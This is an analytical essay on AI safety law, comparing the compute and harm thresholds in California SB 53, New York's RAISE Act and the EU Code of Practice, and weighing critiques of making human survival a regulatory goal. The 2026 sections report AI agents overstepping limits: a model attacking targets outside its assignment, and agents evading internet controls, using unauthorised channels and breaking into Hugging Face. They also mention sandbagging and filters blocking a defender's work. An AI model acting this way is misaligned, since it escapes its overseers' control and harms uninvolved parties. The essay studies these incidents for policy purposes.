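A ceiling on the probability of extinction is difficult to apply to AI, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate how likely a given model is to kill everyone. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that do not need such an estimate. Whether a law applies depends mainly on how much computing power the developer used to train a model, which officials can check. The laws also describe the harm developers should guard against, which in the two US states starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

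Drink-driving laws work in a similar way. Police officers measure the alcohol in a driver's blood rather than estimate the driver's chance of killing someone. Anyone over the limit has broken the law, even if they drove safely. The limit is a poor measure of risk for some drivers, but officers can apply it in minutes, and drivers can't get around it by producing a lower estimate of their own risk.

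An AI company that had to show its risk was below 1 in 100 million could probably find experts to produce that number, but it would have more trouble disguising the size of a training run. A rule about something observable also requires less agreement about the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent and someone who puts it near zero might both want the largest developers to test whether their models can help terrorists.

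California's legislators had these advantages in mind when they wrote SB 53. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers determine before training whether the law will apply to them.

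### From extinction to computing power

Regulators use a smaller disaster as a proxy for extinction, a dangerous ability as a proxy for that disaster, and an amount of computation as a proxy for that ability. Each proxy makes the rule easier to apply but loses some information about the risk.

A law can reasonably use a smaller disaster as a substitute for extinction when both would come about in the same way. Someone who used an AI model to design a pathogen might kill 60 people or several billion, and the same safeguards might prevent both. But the law then ignores the difference in scale. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of enabling a chemical attack that kills 100 people, and another has a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of enabling a pandemic that kills everyone. The first model causes 0.1 expected deaths a year and the second causes 8,000. Yet if the law counts any incident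 with more than 50 deaths, the first is a thousand times more likely to cause such an incident, so a regulator who ranked models by that probability would give priority to the less dangerous one.

Regulators also prefer to act before the smaller disaster happens, so they use capability thresholds. The harm a capability causes depends on how many people try to misuse it and how well the safeguards work, as the earlier example of an engineered pandemic showed.

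A model's risk also depends on how it tends to behave. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists tendencies such as power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems separately from abilities. A very capable model that reliably stays within its instructions may be safer than a weaker one that does not. Capability tests can also miss abilities, and the Code asks companies to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend generous safety margins.

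Companies can test a model's abilities only once they have at least partly trained it, and good tests are slow and expensive. Legislators therefore use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), as an early filter. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations to capture the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that developers should know in advance when they will exceed the threshold, because training takes considerable planning.

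The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year, and the first model with some dangerous ability takes slightly more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. A rival that builds an equally dangerous model a year later needs only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, so neither state's law covers it. After a little over two years, the amount needed drops below the EU's threshold too. The thresholds would then miss later developers, which may well be less careful than the first. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote in the law itself that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

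A training threshold also leaves out the computation used to run a model. A developer can often improve a model's answers by letting it work on each problem for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. California and New York do count later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold simply by splitting training into stages.

These weaknesses matter less if regulators use the compute threshold only to select models for closer inspection. Raman and colleagues describe compute as a common initial way to identify models that need more oversight. Compute suits that purpose fairly well, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

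### The enacted laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act originally covered a model only if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations and spent more than $100 million on computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators then replaced much of the Act with language close to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* gives January 2027 as the start of enforcement. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended text. The EU AI Act sets duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and companies can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply.

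| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | The same, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage | No number; a significant impact on the EU market, through wide reach or harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, that can spread at scale |
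| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate a model; no revenue test |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories to the Code may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable |
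| Extinction or loss of control | The definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control but does not name extinction | The same | The definition of systemic risk names neither; the Code makes loss of control a risk that every signatory must assess |

The two state laws count a disaster only if a model contributes to it in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". Both laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so they could leave out a serious risk to human survival if the military used AI in nuclear planning.

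Neither state requires a developer to reach a particular level of safety. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that sets out the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it applies. Because the developer writes the framework itself, it can avoid violations by promising little. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the first fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

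Under both laws, a large developer can withdraw a commitment in its framework without anyone's permission. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws therefore hold a developer to a commitment only until it publishes a framework without that commitment. Publication still has some value, because journalists, investors and rivals can see what has changed.

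The laws cover few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 currently applies to five to eight companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act leaves out firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models. The Act also exempts academic research at accredited New York universities, whatever the research involves.

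The EU can correct its compute threshold more easily. Under the consolidated law in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission must also amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

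That last power could weaken the law's protection against extinction. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model that can help people make a pathogen today will still be able to do so in three years, when it will be far from the most advanced. A threshold that rises with the most advanced models may stop covering such models just as many more developers become able to build them.

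The Code of Practice goes further than the US laws by requiring a company to decide whether to proceed. The four named risks are loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed an ability, the model becomes more capable, or people get around the safeguards. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and reduce the risks before it proceeds.

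The Code leaves each company to define what "acceptable" means and justify its definition. A company may express its estimate of a risk as a probability or with a word such as "moderate". An official can check whether a model has reached a tier, but the law gives no figure for checking whether the tier is set at the right level. The EU therefore has a procedure for applying a risk limit but no common limit. Whether regulators or outside auditors, such as those Illinois's SB 315 provides for, can constrain the limits that companies set is a question about institutions.

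### Whether 50 deaths can stand in for extinction

A law about incidents with more than 50 victims literally covers extinction, because any event that kills everyone kills more than 50 people. The low threshold also has some advantages for preventing extinction. Courts and juries can recognise such an incident. Small disasters are likely to be more frequent than large ones, so officials may get a chance to learn from them. And if the same weakness could lead to either, a company that fixes it to prevent 50 deaths also makes billions of deaths less likely.

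An earlier version of SB 53, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the threshold at 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as 50. The change affects which chemical attacks qualify, but it hardly matters for existential risk, because anything that could threaten humanity would easily exceed either number.

A safeguard against a small disaster may do little against a much larger one. A company could stop amateurs from getting help with nerve gas and still have no way to shut down a model that had copied itself onto thousands of computers. Both dangers meet the legal definition, but the law doesn't require the company to treat the second as more serious. If the company addresses the most likely incidents first, it may never get to the ones that threaten everyone.

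The requirement of a "single incident" excludes gradual catastrophes. AI systems might slowly take over so many economic and military decisions that people could no longer recover control, without any one event that injured more than 50 people. The text also doesn't settle whether a very unlikely catastrophe counts as a "material" risk. A 1 in 1 million yearly chance of causing extinction might seem too small to be material, but a court could reasonably hold that it is material because the harm is so great.

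The reporting rules have a related weakness. In both states, a loss of control is a reportable incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation (AFP, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, 2026). It is not clear that either law would require a report of an attack like that unless it hurt somebody or involved the specified kind of deception. This gap matters because harmless failures are the best evidence regulators are likely to get about a disaster that can happen only once.

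Regulators pursuing a survival goal could keep the 50-death definition as a general trigger and add a stricter rule for dangers whose death toll might keep rising past 50. For example, they could require stronger safeguards when a hazard can spread by itself, as a pathogen or a self-copying AI system can, or when nobody could reverse the damage. The Code of Practice already lists harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that companies should consider when identifying systemic risks, but it sets no separate limit for that feature.

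### Company frameworks

The US laws largely enforce companies' own frameworks, so their effect depends heavily on what those frameworks contain. The frameworks grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define such thresholds too.

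The companies have generally defined severe harm on a larger scale than the state laws. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is much closer to a global catastrophe than California's threshold of 50 victims, but still far short of extinction. Most frameworks then set thresholds for the capabilities that could cause such harm, particularly cyberattacks, autonomous operation and help with weapons of mass destruction.

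Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, think this focus is too narrow. Their first draft, in November 2024, mainly covered malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After consulting companies, officials and academics, they widened the definition of intolerable risk to include inequality, economic loss, unwelcome changes in social values and severe harm to human rights. Their list now includes discrimination and toxic content as well as biological weapons. They argue that focusing on advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities can distract companies from the damage that AI already does.

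This is a fair criticism of the frameworks as general safety policies. For a survival goal, though, the wider definition makes matters worse, because it groups a permanent loss of human control with harms that societies have repeatedly survived and partly corrected. Raman and colleagues' advice on method is more useful. They want companies to set thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and to err on the side of safety while the evidence is poor. They also want many kinds of people to help set the thresholds and, like Russell, would put the burden of proof on developers.

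Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation SaferAI, published the most detailed assessment of the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the difficulty of the problem does not fully explain the low scores.

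The frameworks were weakest in several of the areas that matter most for survival. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk. For loss of control, the frameworks typically described open research questions rather than safeguards. Many companies also said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

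The scores are harsh partly because Stelling and colleagues compare a very young industry with much older ones, using a model of risk management that SaferAI itself helped to develop. They also scored documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. But a regulator enforcing a framework can enforce only what the company has written down, so the documents are the right thing to examine when judging these laws.

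*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why regulators cannot simply order companies to follow existing standards. The main international standards for managing AI risk deal with systems built for narrow purposes. A hospital can list a scanner's intended uses and most of the ways staff might misuse it. But a general-purpose model's abilities change with the instructions and tools people give it, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

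Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems by cause. In some cases scientists disagree about what works, in others AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and in the rest people agree on what to do but don't do it. They offer no solutions, but the distinction is useful to a regulator because enforcement can help where companies neglect an agreed practice. A legal duty to measure a danger may produce little more than paperwork if scientists haven't agreed on how to measure it.

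### How the thresholds held in 2026

The most serious test of the frameworks so far came in 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra approached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and the company began releasing it two days later.

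OpenAI justified the release by saying it could separate what the model was able to do from what most customers could get it to do. The generally available version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber capabilities. The threshold changed the company's conduct, since Astra would presumably have been easier to use for hacking without it. But it only triggered safeguards and did not stop the release.

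One objection is that safety then depends entirely on the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and the filters are meant to prevent such behaviour. Still, restricting customers' access mainly addresses misuse by customers, and does much less about a model that exceeds its instructions while its own developer is running it.

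OpenAI did hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for that kind of behaviour. It shelved the planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had released the model's predecessor even though it reached the highest level of capability. This difference is a good reason to include tests of behaviour in any legal threshold.

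Anthropic's earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company dropped the pledge, before ever having to act on it, in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under that version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more heavily on published safety plans and risk reports.

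A serious argument for the change is that if a cautious company stops while a reckless one continues, the world may get the same dangerous system slightly later and from a worse developer. The objection is that such a condition fails when a pause would matter most. Two evenly matched companies with the same policy would never pause, even when each would gladly stop if the other did. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards can decline across the industry. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its 2026 article on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*.

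Anthropic's position supports the case for a binding rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. If competition prevents a company from keeping a promise to pause, a law that also applies to its competitors removes much of that excuse. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not remove it, because they enforce whatever each company has chosen to promise.

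Where a company places its thresholds can matter as much as whether it respects them. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true, because a model can make capable attackers more dangerous without helping them invent a new kind of weapon. But an outsider who learned only that the model was below the threshold would underestimate the danger.

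### Coverage of the invented case

Coverage under the three laws depends on whether the invented activity involves training an AI model and how much computation the training takes, not on the activity's chance of causing extinction. The table assumes that the firm offers its product in all three places and has $500 billion in revenue in every version.

| Version of the activity | Yearly chance of extinction | California and New York | European Union |
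|---|---|---|---|
| AI model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | 1 in 1 million | Applies | Presumed to apply |
| The same model, with the safeguard | 1 in 10 million | Applies | Presumed to apply |
| AI model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations | 1 in 1 million | Does not apply | Presumed to apply |
| AI model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations | 1 in 1,000 | Does not apply | Applies only if the model has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it |
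| Virus research that trains no AI model | 1 in 1 million | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is a thousand times as dangerous as the models above it that lack the safeguard, yet it may fall outside all three laws. Conversely, a firm whose model used 2 × 10^26 operations would have to comply even if everyone agreed that the model had no chance of causing extinction, although in the EU the firm could contest the classification.

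Even where the state laws apply, they would not require the $20 billion safeguard unless the firm had promised it in its own framework. If it had, the firm would have to install the safeguard or publish a change to the framework, and it could be fined for any violation in the meantime. A firm that signed the EU's Code would have to decide whether the model's risk was acceptable without the safeguard and persuade the regulator that its reasons were sound. It could describe the risk as "low" without stating that the chance was 1 in 1 million.

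## The case against making existential risk a regulatory goal

California, New York and the EU mostly regulate smaller harms and treat human survival as a secondary concern. Several critics warn that making survival an explicit goal could write a small group's values into law, favour measures that leave society more fragile, or draw attention away from people whom AI already harms.

### Whose values the goal contains

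In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) welcome the study of human extinction but object to the definitions that dominate it. Both worked in the field when they published the original version (Cremer and Kemp 2021), Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

"Democratising Risk" argues that existential risk studies grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that it would be valuable for people to become more than human, perhaps with enhanced bodies or digital minds. Total utilitarianism is the belief that we should maximise total well-being, so creating a happy person counts in the same way as helping someone who already exists. Strong longtermism is the belief that, at least in some situations, we should do whatever has the best expected effect on the far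 future.

These beliefs explain why Bostrom puts a permanent halt to technological progress in the same category as extinction, even if people go on living well. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. Their evidence about public opinion is thin, as they partly acknowledge. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90 percent were men, but it doesn't show how many people outside the association share its views. Still, anyone who wants to impose a definition on the whole population should have to show that the population accepts it.

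Representation matters more because these scholars advise governments, and the UN Secretary-General has used the idea of existential risk in a report on the UN's future direction. Much of their funding comes from a few very rich donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by a co-founder of Facebook and his wife, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, although not all of that work concerned existential risk.

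Cremer and Kemp object in part that a survival goal based on techno-utopian values could tolerate too much danger. Their best example of values affecting policy is Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp suggest that he either believes nobody can stop a technology or wants what this one would bring. Someone who only wanted humanity to survive might prefer a ban. They point out that governments have held back technologies before, as with the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war.

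They also think it is a mistake to ask whether a single hazard could kill everyone. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. That might not threaten humanity by itself, but if a nuclear war then destroyed the equipment, the warming that the particles had masked would return very quickly. A regulator who licensed each activity according to its own probability of causing extinction could miss this combination. This problem applies to all the probability ceilings discussed earlier, whatever values they are based on.

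Cremer and Kemp propose several remedies. Scholars should study what might cause extinction separately from the questions of how bad it would be and which kinds of society are worth protecting. They should state their moral assumptions and borrow methods from climate science and disaster planning, fields that consider how vulnerable people are and what harm a response might do. The field should recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs. Policies should go before citizens' assemblies and go ahead only with the approval of ordinary people, who would bear the risk.

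To support this last proposal, they cite work by Hong and Page showing that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a uniform group whose members are individually better. They note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching action. This evidence is encouraging but rather indirect, because an assembly on extinction would judge a danger that nobody has experienced. Its members would also all be people alive today, who may undervalue later generations.

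Ord, a defender of the field, answers by leaving humanity's "potential" open to include every future we might choose. He would first reduce existential risk to a low level, and then have humanity use a "Long Reflection" to decide what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot identify threats to their potential until they know what it is, and that calling a future a dystopia already requires a value judgement. Their reply is persuasive about stagnation and flawed futures but much weaker about extinction, which they agree most people would want to avoid.

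Ord also argues that people with quite different moral views have reasons to prevent existential catastrophe, such as duties to other generations. Cremer and Kemp accept this for extinction but say the argument doesn't establish strong longtermism. Other philosophers would weight each moral theory by how likely it is to be right. Cremer and Kemp object that theories that value enormous future populations then tend to outweigh the rest.

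Shulman and Thornley's argument from citizens' own safety avoids most of this dispute, because a legislature could adopt it without accepting any of the three techno-utopian beliefs. But the legislature would still have to make a value judgment about how much risk to allow. Some philosophers think extinction would be bad because of the suffering it caused, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Kent's collider limits showed that people who all dread extinction could still disagree enormously about what probability to permit if only some of them count future lives.

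### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object mainly to the measures that fear of extinction encourages. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people can keep control of it. They call catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero.

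Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect specialists to agree about this, so they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right. But protecting against one danger can make another worse. Letting only a few closely watched developers build powerful models makes sense if the main threat is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. That concentration is dangerous if the main threat is people using AI to dominate or exploit others. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a compromise can remove this conflict, and they consider estimates of catastrophic risk too poorly grounded to settle it.

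They would therefore focus on resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. They oppose most nonproliferation measures, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Narayanan and Kapoor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | In favour, whatever AI turns out to be |
| Building knowledge | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers, more technical expertise in government | In favour, whatever AI turns out to be |
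| Preparing defences | Early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for software defenders | In favour, whatever AI turns out to be |
| Spreading access and control | Open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), more competition, several regulators instead of one | Cautiously in favour, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control |
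| Nonproliferation | Licences to build or distribute models, bans on open-weight models | Against, with limited exceptions |

They object on practical grounds that nonproliferation would not work for long. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost of training one keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep control. Nonproliferation also creates single points of failure. If most businesses depended on the same few models, an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it at every business that used it, as hackers did with worms that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

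They also doubt that developers can make a model safe against misuse. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. Filtering suspicious email and training staff to recognise it are more effective. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and control dangerous materials, which also helps against terrorists who don't use AI.

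They extended the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe an intervention as more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They argue that an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Their main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

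This position is more moderate than a general case against AI regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has invested too little in resilience. They also favour much of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, such as published safety plans and incident reports. They would find a ceiling like Russell's much harder to accept, because a developer would have to stop before it had harmed anyone.

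Resilience can't help after extinction, because nobody would be left to recover, but it can prevent a smaller disaster from growing into one that kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could readily support the pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package, for example. The two approaches differ when a danger might defeat every later defence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected, but no government can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

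The case for replacing restriction with resilience is strongest where there is evidence that the defences work. In the invented case, suppose better defences halved the activity's 1 in 1 million yearly risk. Licensing and monitoring would then remove nine-tenths of the remaining risk. If everyone alive counts at $10 million each, that reduction would be worth $36 billion, which still exceeds the safeguard's $20 billion cost. If the defences removed nine-tenths of the risk first, licensing and monitoring would be worth only about $7 billion, less than they cost.

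### The incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor published their May essay two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models were taking part in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels.

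Parts of the episode fit the resilience view well. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI monitoring and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions within hours. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It succeeded with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The damage was also limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, includes an account in which the agents reached only five customer datasets.

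The software developer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder for people to secure their software. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open defensive tools. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that safety restrictions put American models at a disadvantage, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026).

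Other commentators treated the attack as a serious failure of a familiar kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from a sociological term for failures that are likely in complicated, tightly connected systems. Schneier, a security expert, compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet, and asked why nobody had charged OpenAI under existing computer-crime law. An article from the Belgian university VUB criticised a popular account that described the agents as successive "civilisations", and said OpenAI had encouraged humanlike descriptions of them.

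People who worry about loss of control drew the opposite lesson. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says that arguments "that were once theoretical are now being borne out by reality", although it agrees that the incidents did no significant damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* connects the attack to exercises the institute ran in 2025, in which monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI models could do.

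The incident does count against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expected a badly behaved system to fail in unimportant settings long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. These agents did fail during a test. But a test is a safe place to discover bad behaviour only if the developer can contain that behaviour, and this failure reached another company's systems, which nobody had given the agents access to.

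The incident also weakens the case for treating controls on developers as extraordinary. The harm had happened, and the developer was directly responsible because no outsider had misused its product. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, a law requiring secure testing would now need less justification than one restricting what companies may release. But the attack didn't show that an AI system could defeat all of society's defences, so it doesn't confirm their critics' more extreme scenarios.

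*AI is not normal technology* argues that *AI as Normal Technology* may be right about policy for the wrong reason. It contends that AI is much more dangerous than the earlier paper claims, and that this makes it even more important not to slow down defenders while adversaries improve their attacks.

### Attention and industry interests

Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, but accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this warning and adds that wealthy countries that put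 extinction first may overlook people in poorer countries who already suffer from misinformation and exploitation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim with three preregistered online experiments on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read none. To keep differences in style from affecting the results, they used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

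Participants then rated which harms AI could cause, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter. The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Effect of the existential headlines in an earlier study | Effect in the June study |
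|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The only rating that fell was the rating of impact in May, and the larger June study did not reproduce the fall. Whichever headlines they had read, participants in the June study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

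These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a few alarming stories make people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about governments, because someone filling in a survey can rate every danger highly, but a legislature has limited time and an agency has a limited budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

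*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse. If AI-generated misinformation made it harder for governments to cooperate in a nuclear crisis, for example, reducing the misinformation would both address a present harm and lower existential risk. Not every present harm has such a connection, so an existential-risk goal could not replace laws on discrimination or fraud.

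Critics argue that warnings of extinction benefit AI companies by making their products seem powerful, attracting investment and steering lawmakers towards rules that protect the largest firms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim about investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the money, and faster development then increased people's fears. The paper also notes that companies' statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. Not all companies welcomed safety rules, either, and some opposed an earlier AI safety bill in California.

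The worry about protecting large firms is more serious, and it holds even if everyone acted in good faith. In the hypothetical case, a rule requiring the $20 billion safeguard could drive out all of the largest firm's competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of nonproliferation. The criticism applies much less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which reserve their heavier duties for large developers.

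### How far the objections reach

Cremer and Kemp make a strong case against putting Bostrom's definition into a statute, but they give little reason to reject a goal of simply keeping humanity alive. They would rather study extinction risk separately from theories about the best possible future. They also fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers and mass surveillance. This concern applies more widely, because governments could use any survival goal that way.

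Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns the measures a government uses. A legislature could adopt human survival as a goal and still pursue it mainly through vaccines, secure software and incident reports. But they also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle would count against any survival goal used to justify restrictions based on a disputed danger.

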